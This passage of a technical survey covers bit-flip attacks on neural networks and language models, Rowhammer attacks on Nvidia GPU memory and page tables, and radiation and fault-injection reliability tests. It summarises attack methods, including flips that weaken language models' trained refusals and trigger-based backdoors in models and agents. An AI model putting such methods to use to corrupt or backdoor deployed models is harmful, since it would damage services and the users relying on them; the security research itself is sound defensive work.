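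In an 8-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, flipping three of its roughly 64 billion weight bits reduced the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, from 67.3% to 0%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged model no longer gave usable answers.

*AttentionBreaker* also reports the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

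perplexity = e^L

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, as in NMT-Stroke. Before the attack, the model's perplexity was 12.6, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12.6 equally likely tokens. The three flips raised the perplexity to 472,000. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of only about 128,000. The damaged model did worse than that because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

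*BitFlipScope* classifies GenBFA as a software-based attack, in contrast to attacks that use Rowhammer. The three flips show how fragile the stored numbers are, but they don't show that an attacker could change those bits on a server.

*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single chosen bit can bring the accuracy of several language models close to zero, in more than one number format. Such bits were found in many layers and several kinds of weight, and a flip that ruined one task tended to ruin others too.

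### Why a few chosen flips do what many random ones do not

In float32, targeted flips do more damage than random ones mostly because the dangerous bits are few but easy to find. About 42% of VGG16's weights are vulnerable, usually through only one of their 32 bits. A random flip therefore has about a 0.42/32, or 1.3%, chance of doing noticeable damage, and it takes about 53 random flips to make such damage more likely than not. An attacker who flips the top exponent bit of a random weight has about a 42% chance of succeeding with one flip, and an attacker who also knows the weights can succeed every time.

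Quantised weights have no exponent, so an attacker has to combine several modest changes. By the gradient estimate from NMT-Stroke, the effect of n flips is roughly

change in loss ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + … + gₙΔwₙ

With random flips, most of these terms are tiny, and the positive and negative ones partly cancel. The search picks large terms that all push the loss in the same direction. A hundred random flips also hit only about one in a million of ResNet-18's bits, so they will probably miss the most damaging ones.

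Rakin and colleagues add that an early error grows as later layers multiply it. When they allowed 20 flips only in the first layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing. With 20 flips in the last layer, it was still 85%. They admit that error growth can't be the whole explanation, because in ResNets the harmful flips were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

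In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found another reason, which is that developers keep a few small groups of numbers in quantised models at high precision. In 8-bit image classifiers, these are mainly the biases (constants that a layer adds to its results), which the software stores as 32-bit integers. In language models, they include the normalisation weights, which the official compressed versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep in float32.

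A flip in a high bit of a 32-bit bias can change it by billions of steps, while a flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128. The steps differ in size, but a bias flip still has a much larger effect. Abumandour and colleagues measured the average squared change that one random flip causes in a classifier's scores before softmax. In six classifiers, this change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of 8-bit weights. The layer adds the bias to every result in one of its channels, so the error affects every image.

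Random flips rarely hit the high-precision numbers, because the 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the bits in the six classifiers and over 99.96% in the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested. They compared random flips across the whole model with random flips in only the high-precision numbers.

| Where the random flips fall | Six image classifiers | Four language models |
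|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the model | up to 64 flips: median accuracy almost unchanged in five | up to 64 flips: down to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs |
| Only in high-precision numbers | up to 32 flips: down to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs | up to 64 flips: down to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs |

A small speech-command model, which takes its input as an image-like array, was the exception among the classifiers. It keeps nearly 10% of its bits at high precision, and random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of the runs. In the second row of the table, the median number of flips in a successful run was never more than 24.

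The difference between the two rows comes entirely from where the flips landed, since nobody ranked the bits or calculated a gradient. If at most 0.04% of a language model's bits are outside the 8-bit weights, 64 random flips have less than a 3% chance of hitting any of them. Yet one model dropped to chance accuracy in 12.5% of runs, so some flips among the 8-bit weights must also ruin the model. Those flips may have hit the scales that blocks of weights share.

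### An attack that doesn't need the weights

Abumandour and colleagues turned this finding into an attack called CoarseHammer. The attacker must know the model's architecture, meaning its layers and the sizes of its sets of numbers, but not the values of those numbers. The attack can use any bit flip in the high-precision numbers.

This removes one obstacle to NMT-Stroke, which is that a user may have trained the public model further. In one test, the victim kept training six classifiers for 50 rounds while the attacker flipped up to four bits per round. Training changed as many as 40% of the 8-bit weights, but four of the classifiers still became no more accurate than guessing in every run. The other two partly recovered between flips, but the average accuracy of ResNet50, the more robust of the two, dropped from 96.1% to 24.6%. Hong and colleagues had found a related weakness in classifiers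 whose developers keep the first ten layers of a public model and train only a new final layer. All the vulnerable weights in the kept layers remained vulnerable, so an attacker could find them in the public version.

CoarseHammer also stands out because Abumandour and colleagues carried it out on real memory. They used Rowhammer against models running in PyTorch on a desktop computer whose memory chips had the usual protection. In the main test, the median attack reduced all four language models, which were fairly small at 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, to 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing. Each attack caused an average of 64 to 67 flips in the high-precision numbers. ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

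An attacker who depends on weak memory cells is much more likely to succeed if any flip in a group will do. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for an attacker who has searched one gigabyte of very resistant memory, in which one bit in 100 million can flip. The chance of getting at least one useful flip was 95% or higher for the six classifiers. The chance of being able to flip one particular bit was 0.26%, and for a fixed list of 28 bits it was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

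An attack that controls the output depends more on which bits flip. NMT-Stroke's constrained search improves the odds by choosing among bits that the memory can flip instead of starting from a fixed list, but the attack still needs every one of the 48 to 93 flips chosen.

### From gibberish to chosen text

*SilentStriker* criticises GenBFA for producing gibberish that reveals the attack. It proposes an attack that makes the most important words in the right answer less likely while keeping the rest of the text natural. A translation model damaged this way would be harder to detect than one that repeats a word, but the attacker would only be preventing the right answer without choosing what replaced it.

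In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) controlled only the length of the output. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which some experts are rarely active in the middle of a text but often active when the model produces the end marker. If bit flips in the gate layer keep it from selecting these experts, the model tends to keep generating text. On a service that charges by the token, the customer pays for the extra text.

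The attacker needs all the model's weights. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect of flips with float32 and 8-bit numbers. They used three flips per expert, changing the numbers in software, and state that they did not flip any bits on a live system. They capped each output at 1,024 tokens, so "infinite" generation in the paper means reaching that limit.

The table shows the results of targeting experts throughout the model. AGNews is a test of sorting news items by topic. Samsum is a test of summarising chat messages, scored from 0 to 1 on the words the summary shares with a human one.

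| Model | Flips | AGNews: increase in length | AGNews: accuracy before, after | Samsum: increase in length | Samsum: score before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 111 | 2,510% | 83.8%, 80.0% | 2,920% | 0.362, 0.252 |
| Phi-3.5 | 48 | 131% | 85.6%, 75.0% | 222% | 0.375, 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 46,400% | 81.0%, 16.0% | 3,040% | 0.364, 0.025 |
| GPT-OSS | 75 | 556% | 80.0%, 79.0% | 177% | 0.199, 0.065 |

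The largest percentages look dramatic because the normal answers are very short. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an increase of 46,400% is possible only if the normal answer is about two tokens long, such as the name of a topic.

Lin and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves the quality of the text. This is roughly true of Mixtral's topic labels, but its summaries became noticeably worse. DeepSeek's text quality collapsed, with a perplexity of over 5 million on the summaries. In Phi, the flips lengthened the AGNews answers by less than switching off 50 experts at random did (215%), so the choice of experts made no clear difference in that test. Targeting only one layer of Phi was more effective, with six flips lengthening answers by 526%.

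The results for GPT-OSS exactly match those for switching the same experts off directly. This would happen if each flip made an expert's bias so negative that the gate layer never selected that expert. Lin and colleagues also tested a coding agent, but only by switching experts off directly. The agent produced about six times as many tokens while planning and reached its step limit on all ten tasks.

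Few attacks control what a language model outputs. Guo and colleagues note that most earlier attacks only make the model worse in general, whereas theirs produces chosen answers to chosen questions. Other researchers have flipped chosen bits to weaken a model's trained refusals. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes flips that link a trigger, a particular input feature, to an output the attacker chooses. The trigger lets the attacker leave outputs for other inputs unchanged, which NMT-Stroke does not do.

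## Rowhammer attacks carried out on real memory

Most of the attacks described so far changed a model's weights in software, but a few research groups have used Rowhammer to flip bits in physical memory. These attacks have ruined image classifiers and language models, and in 2026 they took control of whole computers through the graphics card. None of the experiments used a translation model.

### Why rows leak and who can make them leak

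The charge that holds a bit in a DRAM cell leaks away even if nothing disturbs it, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals, reading the bits and writing them back at full strength. The interval is typically 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4, two common types of main memory, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Rowhammer attacks on image classifiers.

Rowhammer speeds up the leakage of charge from memory cells by repeatedly activating nearby rows. To flip a bit, it has to drain a weak cell before the next refresh restores the charge. If the bit flips in time, the refresh writes the wrong bit back at full strength.

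The number of row activations needed to flip a bit depends on the memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites minimums of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type, so newer memory has been easier to disturb. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit in the memory chip that tracks the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it by also activating decoy rows.

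The disturbance reaches only a few rows, all in the same bank, which is one of the blocks that make up a memory chip. An attacker therefore needs to run a program on the victim's machine and have some of its data stored close to the victim's. Somebody who only sends sentences to a translation service can't choose which rows the server activates. Lin and colleagues mention attacks on ordinary memory from a web page and over a network, but these also hammer rows from inside the victim's machine.

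Customers can share a GPU's memory through time-slicing, in which their programs take turns on the card while their data stays in its memory. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU divides the memory so that no two customers have data in the same bank, and its Confidential Computing gives each customer at least one whole card. Lin and colleagues expect both to prevent attacks on another customer's data.

### From main memory to eight flips on a GPU

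DeepHammer combined Rowhammer with the search for damaging bits. It used a chain of chosen bit flips in ordinary main memory to destroy the accuracy of image classifiers. Fan Yao, who later worked on NMT-Stroke, presented it in 2020 with Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan, two of the three researchers behind progressive bit search. Yao and Fan called the attack "end-to-end". The CoarseHammer attack on language models also used main memory.

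An attacker who wants to damage a model already running on a GPU has to flip bits in the GPU's own memory. *GPUHammer*, from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate Nvidia graphics card. The attack was difficult because Nvidia doesn't publish which addresses share a row, GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, and the card the researchers studied refreshes its rows every 23 milliseconds, which leaves less time for hammering. They worked out the row layout from small differences in response times and made up for the slow memory by sending many requests in parallel.

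The researchers tested three cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They found none on the A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop version of the RTX 3080. The four banks make up about 1% of the A6000's memory, so if the rest is similar, this method can flip nearly 800 cells across the whole card.

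Six of the eight flips turned a 0 into a 1, which can make a small weight very large. Lin and colleagues used four of these against five ImageNet classifiers with float16 weights. The software stores each weight in two bytes at an even address, so a given weak cell always affects the same bit of whichever weight is stored there. That bit was the top exponent bit for two of the four cells and a mantissa bit for the other two.

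Flipping either of the first two cells cut the classifiers' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. The mantissa flips changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a float32 weight, so the attack could do little damage to float32 models.

These figures are the worst results of 50 attempts per model. For each attempt, the researchers moved the model in memory by a random distance so that the weak cell affected a different weight. On average, the worst of the first two attempts removed 20% of the model's original accuracy, and the worst of the first eight removed over 99%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the weights, but one flip in a random weight usually does far less damage than the worst results.

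The attack also depended on how the victim's software managed memory. Lin and colleagues used RAPIDS, a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let them place the victim's weights on a weak cell. They left Nvidia's standard memory manager, which takes longer to reuse memory, for future work.

### Page tables instead of weights

An attacker with only a handful of usable cells can ruin a model but cannot realistically make it produce a chosen sentence. Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, avoid this limitation by targeting the GPU's page tables, which map a program's virtual addresses to physical pages of memory. Flipping a bit in a table entry can redirect one of the program's addresses to a page that contains another page table. The program can then rewrite that table to gain access to any page on the card, including pages with other users'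 data.

Punto Informatico's *Scoperti tre nuovi attacchi Rowhammer contro GPU NVIDIA*, an Italian news report, describes three Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia GPUs. GDDRHammer targets the page tables, and GeForge targets the page directory, another part of the address system. Both can then read and write the computer's main memory unless the owner has turned on the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach also exploits flaws in Nvidia's driver and takes control of the computer even with the IOMMU on.

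*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later attack from the Toronto laboratory and compares the numbers of bit flips, all on an RTX A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Average flips per bank | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 2.2 | control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | control of the computer, IOMMU off |
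| GPUThor | 14,311 | control of the computer, even with ECC on |

TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives a higher average for GDDRHammer, 129 flips per bank. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the difference matters little because one flip in the right part of a page table is enough to take control, and GeForge took control with about two flips per bank.

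These attacks would make a translator on the same card much easier to manipulate. NMT-Stroke needs dozens of suitable weak cells, but somebody who controls the page tables can write any value to any weight, or overwrite the whole model with one trained to mistranslate. With control of the computer, they could instead edit the finished translation. The IOMMU would not protect the weights, because they are in the card's own memory. None of the teams is known to have tried this on a translator.

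### Far more flips with GPUThor

The earlier attacks on GPUs divided their activations about equally between decoy rows and the rows next to the target. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues worked out how the GPU merges repeated requests and how often the memory's built-in defence acts. This let them hammer the rows next to the target more than six times as intensively without triggering the defence.

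They tested four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. For comparison, they ran the older GPUHammer method on the same cards. The last two columns of the table concern 16-byte blocks, which seem to be the unit that ECC protects on these cards.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Number expected by chance |
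|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 |

The paper's main claim is that GPUThor caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, but this compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. On the same card, GPUThor caused between 143 and 2,602 times as many. Its rate on the A5000 is still close to that of Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary DDR4 memory, which causes up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

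The last column assumes that n flips fall at random among N blocks, so that

expected number of blocks with two flips ≈ n² / (2N)

The observed numbers are only slightly higher, which suggests that two flips land in the same block mostly by chance. If so, ten times as many flips produce about 100 times as many double flips. With the 22 flips that the older method produced on the A6000, the chance of even one double flip was about 1 in 140,000. ECC protected well against the earlier attacks because it can correct any single flip in a block, and flips were so rare that two were unlikely to land in the same one.

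More bit flips also make it quicker for an attacker to find one in a useful place. On the A6000 with ECC off, taking control of the computer took nearly 22 hours with the GPUHammer method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

### Errors corrected, detected and missed by ECC

In tests with ECC off, the four cards had 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, both on the A5000. ECC could not have corrected these errors. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly presents these counts as results with ECC on. It also says that the attack took control of all four cards' computers despite ECC, but Lin and colleagues could test this only on the A6000, which they had in their laboratory. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn ECC on.

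The table shows what happened on the A6000 with ECC on, over four banks.

| Flips in one block | Response of the card | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | corrects the error and continues | no total given |
| Two | detects the error and stops all programs | 94 |
| Three | changes a fourth bit, records a correction and continues | 1 |

Corrected errors must have been by far the most common. In the tests with ECC off, only about one damaged block in a thousand on this card had two flips, so ECC probably corrected tens of thousands of errors. The card's own count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so it can't be used to check this estimate.

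When an error is detected, the driver stops every program on the card, which is then unusable until somebody resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour. After nine in the same bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's warranty policy. The operator of a translation service on this card would certainly notice the repeated crashes.

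However, the programs can take up to 10 milliseconds to stop, and a program already running on the GPU can still use the damaged data during this time. ECC may even have made the data worse, because it also tries to correct errors that it can't correct. The 94 detected errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits each. A wrong translation is unlikely to reach the user during the delay, because the software would normally need a command from the CPU to fetch the result, and the card no longer accepts such commands.

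The delay is long enough for an attack on the page tables. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions, and so was the one silent error. With a detected error, the attackers could take control of the computer only if the IOMMU was off, while the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find suitable cells without crashing the card, and then less than two minutes for the attack. They had the card to themselves, so the test shows how an ordinary program can take over the computer it runs on, but not that one cloud customer can attack another.

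A silent error like this one could make a translator return wrong text without warning. It left four wrong bits in a 16-byte block, which holds eight float16 weights. If the positions of those bits were random, the chance that at least one was a top exponent bit would be about 23%. But an attacker who hammered this card without a list of weak cells would have caused 94 crashes and one silent error.

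### Flips that nobody planned

Hammering flips every weak cell within reach whose stored bit can flip in that cell's direction, including cells the attacker would prefer to leave alone. Roy and colleagues address this problem in *ROBBIN*, which studies backdoors. These are bit flips that leave an image classifier working normally until a picture contains a particular trigger pattern, and then make it give a label chosen by the attacker.

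Earlier attacks assumed that the memory could flip exactly the chosen bits. One needs 84 flips at arbitrary positions in ResNet-20, a small classifier, and another needs 12. Later attacks have looser requirements, such as one flip per page or, in the attack from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, a single flip. Even then, hammering can flip other bits, and one unplanned flip in an exponent can ruin the model. Weak cells are also in different places on every chip, even among chips of the same type from the same manufacturer, so an attack that works on one machine can fail on another.

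Roy and colleagues reverse the order of work by first recording all the flips that hammering produces in a particular memory chip. A program then assigns parts of the model to physical pages. For each candidate page, it applies all of that page's flips to a copy of the model, checks the effect on normal pictures and on pictures with the trigger, and keeps the page only if the combined flips help the attack. On three DDR4 chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and the classifiers still labelled more than 83% of normal pictures correctly.

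The attacker needs much the same access as in the NMT-Stroke scenario, including a map of the machine's weak cells. The attacker can reuse this map, so Roy and colleagues consider the method most relevant to services that run the same model on the same machine for a long time, which would include many translation services.

By a rough calculation, an attacker using NMT-Stroke should expect unplanned flips to make between one and three weights enormous, and roughly nine out of ten of these would turn the chosen sentence into nonsense. At Blacksmith's highest rate, a 4,096-byte page has about two weak cells. In a page of float32 weights, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, and perhaps half the weak cells flip from 0 to 1, so each hammered page has about a 3% chance of containing an unplanned flip that makes a weight enormous. The estimate of one to three assumes that each of NMT-Stroke's 48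 to 93 planned flips is in a different page.

The damage would be much worse on some memory. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which 0.05% of cells were vulnerable, or about 16 per page, which would give between 12 and 24 enormous weights. Choosing pages carefully could avoid many of these flips, but the search would have to account for them from the start, as *ROBBIN* does and NMT-Stroke's search does not.

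The same difficulty now arises on GPUs. GPUThor causes about 1.4 flips per 4,096 bytes on the A5000, not far below Blacksmith's rate. With so many vulnerable cells, it is easier to flip a particular bit but harder to leave the neighbouring weights intact.

### Cards without flips

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on one gigabyte of memory on each of several other cards and found no flips. These were the laptop RTX 3080, the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090, the A30 and several workstation cards of the Ada generation, which followed the A6000's. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 belong to the same chip family as the A6000, so sharing that family doesn't make a card vulnerable. These two results contradict a statement elsewhere in the paper that the attack worked on every GDDR6 card tested from the family.

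One consumer card, the RTX 3060, is known to be vulnerable. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDRHammer researchers also succeeded on it. He describes the threat as extending to the Ada generation, but the RTX 3060 and the A6000 are the only cards he names as having been successfully attacked by then. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*, cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory seem to be safe. GPUThor's tests support this for GDDR6X, but they included only one GDDR6X card and no GDDR7 cards.

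The biggest gap in the evidence concerns data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of memory. Many large language models run on these cards. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on the A100, and the stronger GPUThor caused none on the A30. Neither study tested the H100 or any later card with HBM.

Stacked memory may still be vulnerable despite these results. Lin and colleagues mention laboratory tests with special equipment in which bits in HBM2, an older version, began to flip after about 20,000 activations. The weakest cell they found on the A6000 needed not much less, at 12,300. The A100's memory may have a defence that blocks the patterns they tried. It also has error correction built into the memory chips, which would hide single flips.

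Lin and colleagues infer that attackers could still take control of a computer through an A100 or a later data-centre card, because these cards use the same class of ECC, which would also fail to detect triple flips. They did not run GPUThor on an A100, and GPUHammer produced no flips on one. The A100 does handle detected errors better than the workstation cards, because it can stop only the affected program.

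### Nvidia's advice and use outside laboratories

After GPUHammer, Nvidia published a security notice in July 2025 that recommended turning on ECC. Lin and colleagues found that, on the A6000, ECC makes machine-learning programs between 3% and 10% slower and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Some owners therefore leave it off. The advice was sound for the attacks known at the time. Amir (2026) points out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that Nvidia had been recommending ECC for a year when GPUThor appeared.

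The Toronto group told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026, and The Next Web reports that the company issued a new notice on 21 August. Nvidia now advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch the card's error reports and restrict programs they don't trust. It also says the attack produced no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e, the type of stacked memory in the A100.

ECC is still worth having, because it corrects nearly all the flips and turns most of the rest into crashes. The IOMMU blocks the attack that relies on detected errors, but not the one that uses a silent error. The researchers advise cloud providers not to let customers who don't trust each other share a card. That doesn't help an owner who runs a malicious program by mistake, for example one in a downloaded software package.

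No software update can remove the weakness. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes or memory that counts how often each row is activated and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both would require new hardware, and stronger codes would also take up more memory.

When Sims wrote about GDDRHammer earlier in 2026, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. Punto Informatico considered the three attacks known at the time hard to use in practice. GPUThor has since cut the time an attack takes on vulnerable cards to about a minute with ECC off. The Next Web's September 2026 report on GPUThor describes no attack on real users. The researchers plan to release the code on 15 November 2026, which would let others test the attack on their own translation models.

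## Experiments with radiation, lasers and electromagnetic pulses

Rowhammer flips bits only in memory, and software injection changes only the values that a program can reach. A physical disturbance can also hit the circuits that schedule work, fetch instructions or move data. In a beam test, researchers put a running chip in a stream of neutrons and count the errors. In close-range fault injection, they disturb the chip with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a brief irregularity in its power supply or clock.

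### From a neutron beam to a failure rate

Cosmic rays produce neutrons when they hit the atmosphere. At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour, so a single chip can run for thousands of years before one causes a noticeable error. ChipIr, a test facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, produces about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, with a range of energies similar to that of atmospheric neutrons. One minute in this beam delivers as many neutrons as more than 1,800 years of natural exposure at sea level.

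A failure rate follows in two steps:

cross-section = errors / neutrons per cm²

failure rate = cross-section × natural neutrons per cm² per hour

The cross-section is the area of an imaginary target on the chip, such that every neutron that hit it would cause an error. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes the same calculation with the natural rate for New York City. The scaling is valid only if each error comes from a single neutron, as it would in nature. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs of the program to make sure that this condition held.

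Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, provide figures for a worked example. They tested two vision Transformers, ViT and Swin, on Nvidia RTX A2000 graphics cards with ECC on. A vision Transformer has layers much like those of a translation encoder, but its input is a picture cut into patches instead of a sentence cut into tokens. The researchers counted the silent errors that changed the model's classification of a picture. For the pictures on which the models were least confident, the average cross-section was 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², so

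8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 13 ≈ 1.07 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour

or about 11 failures per billion hours, the unit that engineers use. One card running this test without a break would misclassify a picture because of a neutron about once in 10,700 years. An operator with 10,000 such cards would have one such error about every 13 months.

The table shows the same calculation for the other pictures. The last column is each cross-section multiplied by the average number of neutrons per test, which gives roughly the number of errors each result is based on.

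| Pictures | Model | Cross-section (cm²) | Failures per billion hours | Errors per test, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | average of both | 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.7 | 27 |
| Most confident | Swin | 1.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 | 6 |
| Most confident | ViT | 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 | 5 |
| Random | Swin | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 | 5 |
| Random | ViT | 5.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.7 | 2 |

Confidence here means the gap between the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. For one low-confidence picture of a vehicle, the model gave similar probabilities to ambulance, old car and fire truck. A small error can change the predicted class in such cases. Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that tests with random pictures can severely underestimate the failure rate. They report a difference of up to 22 times, but that figure probably rests on only one or two errors in the random set. Their software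 simulation is better evidence for the general point. Faults changed the predicted class of about 51% of the pictures with the lowest confidence and 1.5% of those with the highest.

In translation, several words often fit equally well, so a small error could easily change the model's output, though the result might only be a synonym.

These failure rates exclude the cards' main memory because the researchers aimed the beam only at the processor. Memory is the most sensitive part of a GPU, according to ISIS, the British neutron source that includes ChipIr, although ECC corrects single-bit flips in memory. Nvidia has also tested its chips at ChipIr and uses the failure rates from those tests to help decide how much error correction a design needs.

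### Crashes, silent errors and blocks of wrong numbers

On GPUs, neutrons seem to cause crashes more often than silent errors. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested networks that classify images or detect objects in them on two older Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the K40 and V100. Crashes and hangs outnumbered silent errors in every configuration. The researchers attribute this to the frequent communication between the GPU and CPU, which a fault can interrupt. Turning on ECC increased the crash rate by up to 30%, because double bit flips then stop the program.

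ECC reduced the number of silent errors, but mostly the harmless ones. With ECC off, 8% of the silent errors in YOLOv1, an object detector, changed what it detected. With ECC on, 61% did. The paper also reports that ECC lowered the total rate of silent errors in this network by 21%. Together, these figures would mean that ECC made harmful errors six times as frequent, which is hard to explain. If the rate instead fell to 21% of its level without ECC, harmful errors became only about 1.6 times as frequent, which would be closer to the researchers' conclusion that ECC fails to reduce harmful errors.

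A single neutron can corrupt many numbers. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran only matrix multiplications in the beam, most silent errors affected several entries of the result, often in a rectangular block. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and a fault in the scheduling circuit, which ECC doesn't protect, can corrupt the work of a whole group. In a translation model, each row of the result usually belongs to one token, so a block of wrong numbers could damage the vectors of several tokens.

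Single bit flips in software don't reproduce the share of harmful errors seen in the beam. A mixture of simulated faults, including random values and errors in whole groups of threads, came close. In YOLOv3, a later version of the object detector, the mixture caused harmful errors 8.66 times as often as single bit flips in float32 and 3.53 times as often in float16. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation used only pictures on which the beam had already caused harmful errors. Even so, it suggests that tests that flip one or two bits of a single number, as most tests of language models do, understate the harm from faults in a GPU's control circuits.

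Vision Transformers on GPUs show some of the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 models and collected more than 70 hours of beam data on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) reports that the beam tests showed that ECC reduces silent errors without eliminating them and may increase crashes. A single fault in the scheduler or in the memory that threads share could also produce extremely large numbers, infinities or "not a number" values, which could change the classification.

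By contrast, crashes were much rarer than silent errors on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a much smaller accelerator that plugs into a USB port and calculates with 8-bit integers. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision Transformers on it for 266 hours, equal to about 29 million years of natural exposure. Crashes were rarer because the software that controls the accelerator runs on a separate computer, which was outside the beam. Few silent errors changed the classification, and when one did, the correct class was still among the model's five most likely answers.

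To find the weakest part, Coelho and colleagues ran pieces of two models in the beam, recorded their wrong outputs and fed these into the complete models. The Transformer layers produced the most errors, but those errors rarely changed the classification. Errors in the first step, which calculates a vector for each patch of the picture, changed the classification in 15–20% of cases. This result may not apply to a translation model, which looks up its tokens' vectors in a table instead of calculating them.

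There seems to be no published beam test of a language model, for translation or any other task. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* notes that most studies of GPU reliability have covered general-purpose programs or vision networks. The closest evidence for language models comes from the same paper, which used software to inject faults into GPU instructions. These faults also caused far more crashes than silent errors.

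### Lasers, glitches and skipped instructions

Neutrons strike at random, so a beam test can measure how often a chip fails but cannot easily identify which circuit was responsible. Close-range methods give more control over the place or time of the fault. A laser can hit a particular spot on the chip, but it usually requires removing the packaging. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the chip's wiring without contact. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply, and a clock glitch makes the processor start its next step before finishing the previous one.

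Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, list 17 earlier studies that used physical fault injection against neural networks. Many of the attacks made the processor skip an instruction, a fault that software tests do not reproduce when they only change weights or intermediate results. In one attack, a clock glitch made the processor leave the softmax loop after the first class, so the network put every input in that class. An attacker would have to repeat the glitch for every token to control a translation model's whole output sentence this way.

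One of the listed studies compared number formats under electromagnetic pulses and found that 8-bit integers withstood a single fault better than floating-point numbers, which is consistent with the results from software fault injection.

### Pulses at the Neural Compute Stick

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator for running neural networks on small devices. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, exposed a stick to single electromagnetic pulses while it held one of three image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11). Without a pulse, the classifiers labelled about 71% to 78% of images correctly.

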